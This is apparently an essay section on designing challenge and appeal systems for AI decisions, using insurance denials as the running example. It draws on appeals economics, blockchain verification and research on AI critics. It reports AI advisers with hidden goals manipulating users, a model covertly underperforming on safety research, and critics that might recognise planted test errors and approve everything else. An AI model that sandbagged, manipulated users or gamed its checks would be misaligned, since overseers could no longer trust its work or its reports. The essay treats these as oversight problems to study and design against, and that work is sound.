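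In late 2026, the right to an explanation under Article 86 seems to exist already, but the rules that identify the systems it covers do not yet apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment delayed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, doesn't postpone Article 86 itself. The amendment also exempts many systems already in use by 2 December 2027 unless their designs change significantly, so some people may wait much longer for an explanation.

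### Outsiders and paid checkers

Letting anyone challenge a decision helps when it harms somebody who isn't a party to it. Tomašev and colleagues allow only the client to challenge, which would miss such cases. But outsiders can judge a decision only if they can see the evidence behind it. A blockchain publishes the data a challenger needs, but an insurer can't publish photographs of its customers' homes.

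Outsiders may still notice patterns. A consumer group could find that denials are unusually common in one district, although this would not prove that any particular denial was wrong. Lyons and colleagues point out that individual appeals may not reveal this kind of bias and suggest that audits are better suited to finding it. A ladder could let such a group trigger an audit of the district instead of making it challenge denials one at a time.

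A paid checker can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the whole file, but the checker's incentives depend on how the operator pays. A fixed salary gives the checker little reason to find errors, and a checker the insurer can dismiss has a reason not to find too many. A reward for each successful challenge solves both problems, but it directs effort towards errors that are easy to prove and exposes the ladder to the verifier's dilemma.

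### AI critics

An AI model can read every file as closely as the paid checker reads a few, so it is the obvious candidate for challenger. Research on this role dates back to at least 2024, when McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code that other models had written. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises the results. On code with naturally occurring errors, the critics' comments were preferred to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The critics also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. They sometimes invented bugs, but a person working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone.

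Later work suggests that a critic learns best from real errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a small model to notice when other models misreported data from a table. Training on real mistakes raised its F1 score, which is high only if a critic finds most errors and raises few false alarms, from 69.51% to 78.16%. The improvement carried over to other models and other sets of questions, while training on artificial mistakes carried over less well. Once an insurer has enough overturned denials of its own, it should therefore prefer them to invented ones for training a critic.

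AI critics can also do harm. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17. The reviewing model objected, citing a theorem that didn't support its objection, and the model that had solved the problem changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer in the study often had the opposite fault, restating a solution in polished language and declaring it correct. These cases were picked as clear illustrations and don't show how common either fault is. An appeal ladder offers some protection against false objections, because a separate reviewer rules on each objection before anything changes.

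A critic can also help people notice errors they would otherwise miss. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, while talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal, and people talking to them made the decision that served it 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second model, the warden, monitored the conversation and privately warned the user. The warden was weaker than the adviser, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to oversee AI systems with less capable ones.

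The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. If manipulating a decision and spoiling a good one are equally harmful, then on these figures a warden is worthwhile only if more than about 20% of advisers are manipulative. Wachowiak and colleagues found that some of the extra caution was harmless, such as when users shared a single file instead of a whole folder, so the threshold may be lower. False alarms could still be the larger problem for an assistant that rarely misleads anyone.

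### Shared blind spots

An AI critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the decision maker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This was more common between models with the same developer or architecture. It was also more common between accurate models, so a stronger critic may be less independent of the decision maker.

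Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated the cost of this dependence for a set of ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/r, or about 4.8. The most accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

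Choosing a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with JEV, the inexpensive service that returns a verdict without an explanation. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. The cause could be similar training or unstated grading conventions that no model could have inferred.

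Models also tend to prefer their own output when they act as judges. Much of this preference is justified, because stronger models both answer and judge better. But *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites research reporting that the preference does harm on the questions a model gets wrong. Those are the decisions that a copy of the decision maker would need to challenge.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, show how a model can look like an excellent checker and still miss most errors. They used a benchmark of English sentence pairs, each with a label marking the more acceptable sentence. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. For 19 pairs, at most half of the judges agreed with the label, so those pairs count as flawed here.

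Three models from different companies (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) then chose the better sentence in every pair. Tang and Qu compared the models with individual people and small human panels, always using the remaining judges as the standard.

| Checker | Agreement with the other judges' majority | Flawed items found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Panel of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
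| Each of the three models | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% |

A checker that approved every label would have scored about 94.5% on agreement without finding any flaws. Agreement is therefore almost useless for judging challengers when most decisions are right.

In a later test, the closest to a real challenge, the models saw the label and predicted whether most native speakers would agree with it. They found 28–40% of the flawed items, but with more false alarms. People raise many false alarms too. Only 16% of the pairs that a single person flagged were flawed. The English results are imprecise because there were only 19 flawed items. On a larger French benchmark with 112 flawed items, the models found 38–46%, compared with 50% for one person. The prompts asked for first impressions, so a model that reasons at length might do better.

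A more worrying result came when Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on both benchmarks. On pairs whose labels people supported, these models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate if the main AI checker had flagged the pair than if it had accepted it. The models were also less accurate on items that one person had flagged, but the difference was smaller. An AI challenger may therefore dispute correct decisions that other models would get wrong, and accept wrong ones that all the models would accept.

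### Collusion and self-challenge

A challenger who knows about an error can also be paid to ignore it. Shavell considers a mild version, in which the two parties to a dispute settle instead of appealing and so avoid the cost of a hearing. This does no harm in his model, because the decision maker dislikes a settlement as much as a reversal and so still chooses an amount that nobody would appeal.

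That result depends on the decision maker being separate from the parties. An insurer that runs its own AI system is both decision maker and party. It could deny every claim, settle with the few homeowners who object, and leave no reversals on record. Counting each settlement as a reversal, both in the published figures and in training, would remove much of the advantage of doing this.

Paying off an outsider is worse, because the person harmed by the decision gets nothing. Suppose an operator gains $300 from a wrong decision that stands, but posts a $1,000 bond behind each decision that goes to whoever successfully challenges it. Being caught costs the operator $1,300, so any bribe between $1,000 and $1,300 leaves both the operator and the challenger better off.

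The operator may not even need a bribe. It can challenge its own decision through a friend or a second account, lose the case, and collect the bond it has just forfeited. It would do this only when an honest challenger is about to act, which is easy to know if the operator runs the system that receives challenges. Let G be the gain from a wrong decision, B the bond, q the chance that an honest challenger finds the error, and s the share of a forfeited bond that the ladder destroys. If the operator always manages to file first, its average profit from a deliberately wrong decision is

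(1 − q) × G − q × s × B.

If the chance of detection is 50% and none of the bond is destroyed, the operator makes $150 on average and the bond has no deterrent effect. Without self-challenge, the operator would lose $350 on average. Destroying more than 30% of the bond makes the scheme unprofitable again. Instead of being destroyed, that share could go to a charity or any other recipient that neither side controls.

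However, destroying part of the bond makes bribery easier. If half is destroyed, an honest challenger earns only $500 for winning, and the range of bribes both sides would accept widens to between $500 and $1,300. The best defence is to let many people challenge. If three challengers have found the error, each can demand at least $500, because each could earn that much by challenging after the other two had agreed to keep quiet. Silencing all three would cost at least $1,500, which is more than the operator would save.

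The operator could also have an ally bring a deliberately weak challenge and lose, so that a wrong decision appears to have survived review. The simplest protection is to let someone else challenge the same decision with new evidence or a new argument.

### What independence requires

Separate ownership prevents some of these schemes. Nobody who benefits from a decision should choose, pay or be able to dismiss the only party allowed to challenge it. Challengers also need a way to file that the operator can't read or delay, because self-challenge works only if it is filed before anyone else's challenge.

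Separate ownership doesn't guarantee that an AI challenger is independent, because two companies may run the same model, and two copies of a model can miss the same error without colluding. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had silently done worse work on some safety research. An operator therefore can't treat an AI critic's silence as evidence that there was nothing to report. The operator should test the critic on the decision maker's known errors and count how many it finds.

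Giving the challenger different evidence may matter more than using a different model. A second company's model could easily repeat the first model's mistake if it sees only the same photographs of the kitchen floor, while a weaker model that can also contact the plumber might avoid it.

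## Keeping challengers at work when errors are rare

Contacting the plumber costs money, so a challenger has to decide whether to do it. The decision is easy for a homeowner with a denied claim, who already suspects an error and stands to gain $2,400. A professional challenger or a company that runs an AI critic faces the verifier's dilemma, because it has to pay for each check before knowing whether the file contains an error.

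The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena about Ethereum, a large blockchain. According to Truebit, the company Teutsch founded, the paper argued that participants may lack an incentive to verify blocks they did not create.

### Deliberate errors

Suppose first that errors are deliberate. An operator gains g from each wrong decision that stands but loses a bond D if a challenger catches it. The challenger pays c to check a decision and receives a reward R for finding it wrong. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyses a slightly more complicated version for optimistic rollups.

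If the challenger checked everything, the operator would stop cheating. The challenger would then find nothing and stop checking, and the operator would start cheating again. In the only equilibrium, the operator cheats at random and the challenger checks at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

Let x be the share of decisions on which the operator cheats. A check earns x × R on average and costs c, so the challenger is indifferent when

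x = c / R.

Let y be the share of decisions that the challenger checks. Cheating gains g with probability 1 − y and loses D with probability y, so the operator is indifferent when (1 − y) × g = y × D, or

y = g / (g + D).

Cheating can't stay at zero because the challenger would stop checking. If the challenger checked every decision, the operator would stop cheating and there would be nothing to find, so checking can't stay at 100% either. The formula for the rate of cheating doesn't include the bond. A bigger bond alone makes cheating less attractive at the current rate of checking, so the challenger can check less often before cheating becomes profitable again. In this table, a check costs $1 and the operator gains $300 from a wrong decision that stands.

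| Reward and bond | Decisions with cheating | Decisions checked | Unnoticed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $50, bond $1,000 | 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| Reward $50, bond $3,000 | 2% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Reward $200, bond $1,000 | 0.5% | 23% | 0.4% |

Tripling the bond makes unnoticed cheating more common, while quadrupling the reward cuts it by three quarters.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the challenger receives the whole bond, so a bigger bond also raises the reward and makes cheating rarer. Challengers also lose a stake of their own if a false result gets through. A bigger bond can still make unnoticed cheating slightly more likely, as it does in their example when the bond rises from $1 million to $10 million. Their forum summary, *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, lists a bigger bond among the ways to make failure less likely, but by their own formula this is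 true in the example only above $10 million.

Adding challengers doesn't help in this model, because each relies on the others and checks less, leaving the chance that at least one checks unchanged. In the $1 million example, a single challenger checks 99.9% of the time. With twelve, each checks about 44% of the time, and false claims become nearly six times as common. This conflicts with the earlier advice to let many people challenge as a protection against bribery, a risk the model leaves out. An operator can keep that protection by letting anyone challenge but paying only a few to check regularly.

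The same problem arises when both sides are AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one language model to solve programming problems and another to find bugs in the solutions. The rewards and penalties were training signals instead of money. In their theoretical model, too, a heavier penalty for the solver reduces auditing and leaves the solver's equilibrium error rate unchanged. In laboratory experiments they cite, heavier punishment led people to inspect less, as the theory predicts, but it also deterred offenders more than predicted.

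Models in training may never settle at the equilibrium rates, so Agarwal and colleagues used a controller that kept adjusting the rewards. In a single training run of a small model, the share of problems it answered incorrectly fell from 62% to 29%, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards. It also gave fewer wrong answers on an unfamiliar test, but partly because it declined to answer much more often.

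### Honest mistakes

Most of an AI system's errors are probably not deliberate, and honest mistakes don't become more common when challengers stop looking. If a share e of decisions is wrong, checking pays only if

e × R > c.

If a check costs $1 and the reward for finding an error is $50, checking decisions at random covers its cost only when at least 2% of them are wrong. At an error rate of 1.5%, no challenger who cares only about money would check at random, and the errors would stand. An operator who was cheating would then cheat more, until checking paid again. Honest errors don't increase when checking stops, so these challengers would have no reason to return.

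The formula also assumes that a check always finds the error. In Tang and Qu's English test, one person found 47% of the flawed items. A challenger who found errors at that rate would need an error rate above 4%, before counting the cost of false alarms.

Challengers can improve their odds of finding an error by checking only decisions that look doubtful, but this leaves confident errors unexamined. Cheaper checks also lower the error rate needed to make challenging worthwhile. At one cent per check, 0.02% is enough, but an operator with access to such a check should run it on every decision. The dilemma therefore mostly concerns expensive checks, such as phoning a plumber or repeating an experiment.

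### The Operator protocol

In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose a ladder for work by AI agents in which anyone can challenge any ruling. An agent posts a bond and submits its result with supporting evidence. During the challenge window, anyone can stake money against the result and present evidence that it is wrong. The network then selects a verifier or a panel to rule on the dispute. That ruling opens another window, in which a new challenger can take it to a new verifier. The process ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged. Verifiers also post bonds, which they can lose if they rule wrongly.

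The protocol depends on the condition

B > F / P,

where B is the bond, F is the cost of a challenge and P is the estimated probability that an error exists. This is the condition for honest mistakes in another form. If a challenge costs $1 and 2% of results are wrong, the bond must exceed $50. Shi and Joo conclude that correctness is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

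This conclusion doesn't follow. If every result is correct, P is zero and no bond is large enough. Anyone who keeps checking would save money by stopping, so the equilibrium fails unless checking is free. Shi and Joo miss this because they use P for two different probabilities. In the challenger's calculation, P is the chance that a result is wrong. In the agent's calculation, it is the chance that somebody challenges a wrong result, which can be high only if somebody is already checking.

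The condition also leaves out what the agent gains by cheating. A $60 bond meets the condition when a challenge costs $1 and 2% of results are wrong. But an agent that would gain $300 from a wrong result will still cheat unless its chance of losing the bond is above 83%.

Shi and Joo state their most important assumption, that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error "at finite cost". But a finite cost can still exceed the reward, so someone who could find an error may have no reason to look. They recommend limiting the protocol to tasks whose errors are practical to expose. They also suggest subsidising challengers where errors seem unlikely, in which case the subsidy, rather than the bond, would keep people checking. Shi and Joo expect the protocol to become more effective as language models improve, because checking will cost less and find more errors. But better models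 will also make fewer errors, which raises the bond the condition requires.

### Winning a challenge and still losing money

A challenger who finds an error may not collect the reward. In *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) study this problem when some challengers secretly work with the cheat. They assume that these allies are fewer than half of the challengers, that everyone knows all the costs and rewards, and that any honest challenge exposes the fraud. They look for rules under which honest challengers at least break even on average and the cheat's side loses a set share of the bond.

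If only one challenger can win the reward, the result depends on who controls the order of challenges. When the cheat can sell first place, an ally outbids everyone else, because the payment goes back to the cheat. Honest challengers then never win and lose what they spent on checking. If an outsider sells it instead, honest challengers bid against each other. They have already paid for their checks, so they bid up to almost the whole remaining value of the reward and never recover that cost.

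When a random draw decides who comes first, honest challengers can break even, but the reward must cover every challenger's check plus the cost of pursuing the dispute. With 20 challengers, a $1 check and a $30 dispute cost, the reward must be at least 20 × $1 + $30 = $50.

Lee and colleagues prefer to pay everyone who brings a valid challenge an equal share. Challengers then gain nothing by coming first, and the cheat's allies recover only their own shares. Under their assumptions this costs more than a random draw, because all 20 challengers must recover the full $31, or $620 in total. In one case they describe, the necessary bond doesn't depend on the number of challengers, but this requires the cheat's allies to be a large enough fraction of the total. Otherwise the bond must grow with that number. An operator could reduce the cost by holding one hearing for all challenges to the same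 decision.

Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, calculates how little a cheat can lose after being caught. Suppose the winner of a dispute receives a share α of the bond D. A cheat who wins through a second account, as in the self-challenge scheme described earlier, loses only (1 − α) × D. A cheat without such an account can instead auction the right to win the dispute first. With n bidders, the cheat's average loss is

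(1 − α) × D + 2μ / (n + 1),

where μ is the largest possible difference between the bidders' valuations of the reward. With a $1,000 bond, a 90% reward share and a μ of $20, the cheat loses $110 if three challengers bid and $102 if nineteen do. If the winner receives the whole bond, those losses fall to $10 and $2. More generous rewards and more challengers can therefore weaken the deterrent.

The auction may attract fewer bidders than Lee expects, because Lee compares the cost of bidding with the winner's gain even though most bidders lose. But even without an auction, a cheat can use a second account to react to an honest challenge. Lee proposes holding the reward until the dispute period ends, or having challengers submit sealed decisions that they reveal later. Sealing prevents the cheat and any copycats from reacting to an honest challenge. It requires extra transactions on a blockchain,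 but in other systems a neutral registry could keep challenges confidential at little cost.

### Truebit's planted errors

A secure reward still doesn't make checking worthwhile if errors are too rare. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), which presents the design for Truebit, explains why two simple payment schemes fail. People paid for every check have no reason to check properly, and people who think errors are unlikely won't check if they are paid only for finding them. Truebit therefore pays for finding errors and deliberately plants some, in about one task per 1,000.

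Before presenting an answer, the party doing a computation commits to both a correct and an incorrect version. A random number it could not have predicted then determines which one it presents. Challengers learn whether the error was planted only after they have decided whether to challenge. Anyone who challenges a planted error wins a jackpot, and the customer still receives the correct answer.

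If a check costs $1 and one task in 1,000 has an error, the jackpot must be at least $1,000. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500–5,000% of the cost of the computation. The tax is so high partly because they want several challengers for each task. They calculate that if each task has six challengers on average and an attacker controls one sixth of them, a false answer has less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed.

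The jackpot halves with each additional challenger. This discourages Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. But an attacker could challenge a planted error a hundred times, leaving almost no jackpot for anyone. Honest challengers might then leave, and the attacker could submit a false answer unopposed. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore advise challengers to choose tasks at random, regardless of what happened on earlier ones.

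*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing planted errors and jackpots with a system in which several parties each submit an answer, and a dispute starts if the answers differ. This avoids irregular payments but could work badly for AI systems, which may all give the same wrong answer.

### What each remedy costs

The table compares ways of checking 10,000 decisions that include 50 honest errors. Each check costs $1 and always finds the error if there is one. Each amount is the minimum the operator must pay. The 10,000 decisions also include the 150 planted errors.

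| Arrangement | Cost | Honest errors found |
|---|---|---|
| $50 reward | $0 | 0 |
| $200 reward | $10,000 | 50 |
| $50 reward and 150 planted errors | $10,000 | 50 |
| $1 paid for each check | $10,000 | 50, if the checker does the work |
| Random audit of 10% | $1,000 | About 5 |

Every arrangement must pay at least the checker's own cost for a complete check. Planting more errors lets the operator keep the reward the same as the AI system improves. If the honest errors fall from 50 to 5, the reward must rise to $2,000 without planted errors, but it can stay at $50 if the operator plants 195. Audits cost less here only because they cover fewer decisions. They also don't depend on anyone's hope of a reward, and they give the operator an estimate of the honest error rate, which it needs to decide how many errors to plant.

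### Proving that a checker did the work

An operator that pays for checks needs evidence that they took place. Mamageishvili and Felten suggest requiring checkers to report on random tasks, which they can identify only by doing the computation. Suppose checking costs $1, reporting is free, a correct report earns $50, and a missed one costs $50. Checking is then better than skipping the work when reports are due on more than 1% of tasks, but the checker covers its costs only above 2%.

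*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar lottery, which ran on a test network with ten operators watching two rollups. Checkers could still agree to share one computation, so the design rewards any member who secretly reports the group. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes picking a checker at random and asking for data that only someone who has done the computation should have. In Lee's model, tests in under 1% of periods and penalties below $1,000 can be enough to keep checkers attentive.

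One operator can also do the computation once and collect payment under many names. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, show that if the total reward doesn't fall as names are added, an equilibrium with one name per operator can support at most

1 + 2 × (cost of each additional name / cost of running the computation)

independent operators. For Arbitrum One, a large rollup, they put this limit at two. Requiring a longer proof for each name raises it to 29. A total reward that shrinks after a certain number of names could support 30 without longer proofs. A ladder that pays ten AI critics has the same weakness if one company can run a single model and submit its verdict ten times.

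For language models, verifiers usually prove they did the work by repeating the original computation. *VeriLLM* (2025) assumes that a verifier who skips this step has a negligible chance of guessing a result close enough to pass. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) fixes the hardware and software so that a repeated run produces exactly the same output. Users can request light audits, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat the run with no penalty at stake. A full challenge brings in a larger committee, and the operator can lose its bond.

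These methods can show that a company ran the model it promised, but not that the model was right. If an AI system classifies a burst pipe as a slow leak, an exact rerun will repeat the mistake. Catching planted errors is better evidence that a checker is examining the decision itself.

### Planting errors in AI work

Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Rahman showing that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. Planted errors also help when the operator owns the AI critic and doesn't need to pay it a reward, because they make it harder for the critic to score well by approving everything.

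The critic must not be able to recognise a planted error as a test. If it could spot all 150 planted errors in the earlier example at a glance, it could flag those and ignore the other 9,850 files, and the operator would still record a perfect detection rate. The earlier evidence that leading models can detect evaluations makes this a realistic concern.

Planted errors are probably easiest to recognise when they are invented. It would be better to use denials that reviewers have already overturned, with names, dates and amounts changed, or mistakes made by an earlier version of the AI system. The file format, processing time and style of explanation should also match those of ordinary decisions. The operator should use each planted error only once, because challengers may keep records of old ones and train their models on them.

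Truebit's rules on timing also apply here. A random draw should select the files only after the decision maker has finished with them, and challengers should not learn which ones were planted until the challenge window has closed. Reviewers shouldn't know either, because they might treat those files differently. Few employees should have access to the list of planted files, which would be worth $7,500 to a dishonest challenger paid $50 per error.

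Planted errors also must not harm anyone. The insurer could send the homeowner the correct decision while showing challengers a copy of the file with a wrong one. But a challenger who phoned the homeowner would discover the difference, so this works only for checks that rely on the file alone. For other checks, the insurer would have to delay the real letter until the challenge window closed. If an agent can delete data or send money, its planted errors need a separate test environment, which is harder to disguise.

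An operator can plant only errors it already knows about. If every planted error involves misread water stains, challengers will learn to look for water stains. Random audits of decisions challengers accepted can reveal other kinds of error, which the operator can then plant in later batches.

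## Setting the price of a challenge

Rewards and planted errors give challengers a reason to look for mistakes. The operator must also discourage them from challenging everything, because a challenge usually burdens the challenger less than it burdens everyone else. The operator can charge a fee, require a bond, ration challenges, or make each one take some work.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that winning a challenge is worth G to the challenger, preparing it costs a whatever the outcome, and losing it forfeits a bond B. If the chance of winning is p, a challenge pays on average when

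p × G − (1 − p) × B − a > 0,

which is the same as

p > (a + B) / (G + B).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The earlier calculation for the insurance claim left out the homeowner's time. If appealing to the human adjuster takes $50 worth of time, the break-even probability for a $200 bond on a $2,400 claim is 250 / 2,600, or 9.6%.

A review is worth holding when p exceeds C / V, where C is the full cost of the review to everyone involved and V is the value of correcting a wrong decision. Suppose the homeowner spends $50 on the appeal, and the adjuster and the insurer's staff spend another $150. If a correction is worth the disputed $2,400, the threshold is 200 / 2,400, or 8.3%, so the $200 bond is slightly too high. The disputed sum is only a rough guide to V, because the insurer loses what the homeowner gains.

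Writing t for C / V, the bond that makes the two thresholds equal is

B = (t × G − a) / (1 − t).

For the insurance claim, this is about $164. A negative result means too few people would challenge even for free, so the operator should pay them to.

### Why people appeal too often

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) gives an example with larger sums. Reversing a wrong judgment is worth $250,000, both to the appellant and to society. An appeal costs the appellant $40,000, the other side $30,000 and the court $30,000. Appeals are therefore worth holding when the chance of reversal exceeds 100,000 / 250,000, or 40%. But appellants consider only their own costs, so they appeal whenever the chance exceeds 40,000 / 250,000, or 16%.

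Shavell's remedy is a fee equal to the costs that the appellant imposes on others, here $60,000. By the formula above, a forfeitable bond of $100,000 also restores the 40% threshold. The bond must be larger than the fee because only losers pay it. An appellant with a 40% chance of winning has a 60% chance of forfeiting the bond, so the expected loss is $60,000, the same as the fee.

Fees and bonds have the same effect at the threshold but different effects elsewhere. This table shows the appellant's average profit.

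| Chance of winning | No charge | $60,000 fee | $100,000 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10,000 | −$50,000 | −$70,000 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $110,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 90% | $185,000 | $125,000 | $175,000 |

On average, the bond costs people with strong cases less and people with weak cases more. An appellant with a 90% chance of winning forfeits only $10,000 on average, which leaves $50,000 of other people's costs uncovered. In an AI ladder, the operator whose system made the error is the obvious party to pay the rest, and paying would give it another reason to prevent errors.

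Bonds are worse than fees for cautious people because they widen the gap between winning and losing. In Shavell's example, an appellant ends up either $150,000 ahead or $100,000 behind with the fee, and either $210,000 ahead or $140,000 behind with the bond. The next table shows the lowest chance of winning at which different people would appeal. The cautious people in it care about proportional changes in their wealth, so halving it is as bad for them as doubling it is good.

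| Appellant | No charge | $60,000 fee | $100,000 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 16% | 40% | 40% |
| Cautious, with $300,000 | 21% | 50% | 54% |
| Cautious, with $150,000 | 26% | 61% | 76% |

Someone with less than $140,000 could not cover a loss under the bond. A price that is right for a company can therefore deter an individual with a good case. This is another reason, besides European law, to reserve bonds mainly for professional challengers, who can spread their losses over many cases.

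Actual court fees are much lower than Shavell's theory recommends. When he wrote, filing an appeal cost $450 in the federal appeals courts, $300 in Massachusetts and $655 in California, and about three-quarters of appeals in American courts failed. One would expect a high failure rate if appeals were too cheap, but it could also mean that appeal judges are reluctant to reverse. Shavell thinks even crude estimates of the costs would justify higher fees, but he acknowledges that significant fees conflict with the view that everyone should have access to an appeal.

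### When a correction helps other people

A reversal can also be worth more or less to society than to the appellant. For example, it may clarify the law for many later cases, which doesn't benefit the appellant. Shavell's solution is for the court to pay or tax successful appellants to make up the difference. If a reversal is worth $100,000 to the appellant and $150,000 to society, the court would pay the appellant $50,000. If the appellant values the reversal more than society does, the court would tax the difference. Shavell doubts that courts could use such payments, because nobody knows how much a ruling will change later behaviour.

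This matters more for small claims than for large ones. Suppose a homeowner disputes the denial of a $300 claim, a correction is worth only $300, and the costs are the same as before. The review is worthwhile when the chance of winning exceeds 200 / 300, or 67%. The matching bond is $450, which is more than the claim itself. Almost nobody would post that bond, so a less expensive reviewer would be a better solution.

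But suppose the ruling exposes a fault in the AI system, and repairing it makes the correction worth $2,400. The review is worthwhile if the appeal's chance of success is above 8.3%, but a homeowner who pays no bond appeals only if that chance is above 50 / 300, or 17%. The insurer should charge no bond and pay a $300 reward for winning, which lowers the homeowner's threshold to 50 / 600, or 8.3%. An insurer can estimate this wider value better than a court, since it can retrain its system and count how many other decisions change.

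### Can a price separate good appeals from bad ones?

Shavell's 1995 argument for appeals relied on a price at which people appeal only if the first decision was wrong. His 1996 reply to Edward Schwartz states the condition. Let Rc be the amount a party can expect to win on appeal if the decision was wrong, and Rn the amount if it was right. As long as the reviewer can tell the difference to some extent, Rc is larger. If an appeal costs the party c, the court can set a fee f so that

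Rc > c + f > Rn.

Only people with good cases then appeal. If c alone is more than Rc, a subsidy can produce the same result.

Suppose the adjuster reverses 80% of wrong denials and 20% of correct ones. On a $2,400 claim, a homeowner can expect $1,920 from appealing a wrong denial and $480 from appealing a correct one. If the appeal takes $50 worth of time, any fee between $430 and $1,870 makes appealing worthwhile only when the denial was wrong.

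Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that this works only if judges behave like automatons. A rational judge who knew that only people with good cases appeal would reverse every decision, so Rn would rise to Rc and people with bad cases would appeal too. The state can't prevent this by charging those people more, because it can't identify them. Rasmusen (1995) likewise observed that economists had largely ignored how courts respond to their own errors and to litigants' strategies.

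Shavell proposed a rule forbidding judges to infer anything from the fact that someone had appealed. Schwartz objected that a judge hearing an appeal would do better by breaking the rule. Shavell replied that judges follow it in practice. Teachers of civil procedure had told him that citing the appeal as a reason for a ruling would be unseemly and might be grounds for reversal. This is good evidence of what judges write, but weaker evidence of what influences them.

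A simple version of the contest between appellants and a rational judge has an equilibrium, although Schwartz doubted that the contest would have one. Suppose an insurer has issued 500 wrong denials and 9,500 correct ones, each for $2,400, and an appeal costs $600 in time and fees. The adjuster cares only about ruling correctly, and sees either a strong-looking or a weak-looking file. In equilibrium, all 500 people with wrong denials appeal, and so do 125 people with correct ones. The weak-looking files include 100 from each group, so the adjuster has no reason to prefer either ruling and reverses about 6% of them. Across both kinds of file, people with correct denials win 25% of their appeals, so their expected payout equals the $600 they spend.

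An adjuster who ignored the fact of the appeal would do better overall, with 125 fewer hearings and about 31 fewer wrong reversals, though also about six fewer correct ones. Raising the fee within the separating range doesn't reduce the 125 bad appeals, because the adjuster responds by reversing more of the weak-looking files until bad appeals break even again. Shavell's rule is therefore worth having, but Schwartz is right that the adjuster will be tempted to break it.

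An operator can remove the temptation by hiding which files came from appeals. If it mixes the 500 good appeals with 200 correct denials that nobody appealed, most of the weak-looking files will be correct denials, and the reviewer will do best by upholding them. Every file would need a written objection so that they all look alike, but a language model could write the missing ones. The operator should also hide the size of the bond from the reviewer, since a large bond suggests a confident challenger.

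A bond makes people with bad cases pay more on average, without the operator having to identify them. This is part of what Schwartz thought impossible. With a $500 bond and an adjuster who weighs the evidence, a wrongly denied homeowner forfeits $100 on average, while a correctly denied one forfeits $400. This difference disappears if the reviewer starts reversing every decision.

### Betting on the reviewer's conclusion

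A reviewer can also use bonds to decide which disputes to hear. Christiano (2020) describes such a scheme in *Of arguments and wagers*. He wrote it up in 2014 as a way to delegate decisions to very intelligent machines. Two experts, Alice and Bob, disagree about a question and want to convince Judy, who has less time and knowledge than either. Before hearing their arguments, Judy asks them to bet on what she would conclude if she heard them. If either declines, she can settle the matter without a hearing.

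If both want to bet, Judy looks for the odds that each will accept. Suppose each is two-thirds sure of winning and so will risk $200 to win $100. Judy can take both bets. She pays $100 to whoever convinces her and collects $200 from the other, an arbitrage profit of $100 either way. She then raises the stakes until Alice and Bob nearly agree on the odds or her profit is large enough to pay for her time. If they nearly agree, she adopts those odds as her estimate. Otherwise, she hears the arguments and collects the profit.

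The closer two people are to agreement, the more each must risk to get a hearing. If Judy values her time at $300, two people who are each 67% sure they are right must each risk $600. At 60% the stake rises to $900, and at 51% to $7,650. Small disagreements therefore rarely take up her time. Her pay also doesn't depend on who wins, which removes one reason for bias.

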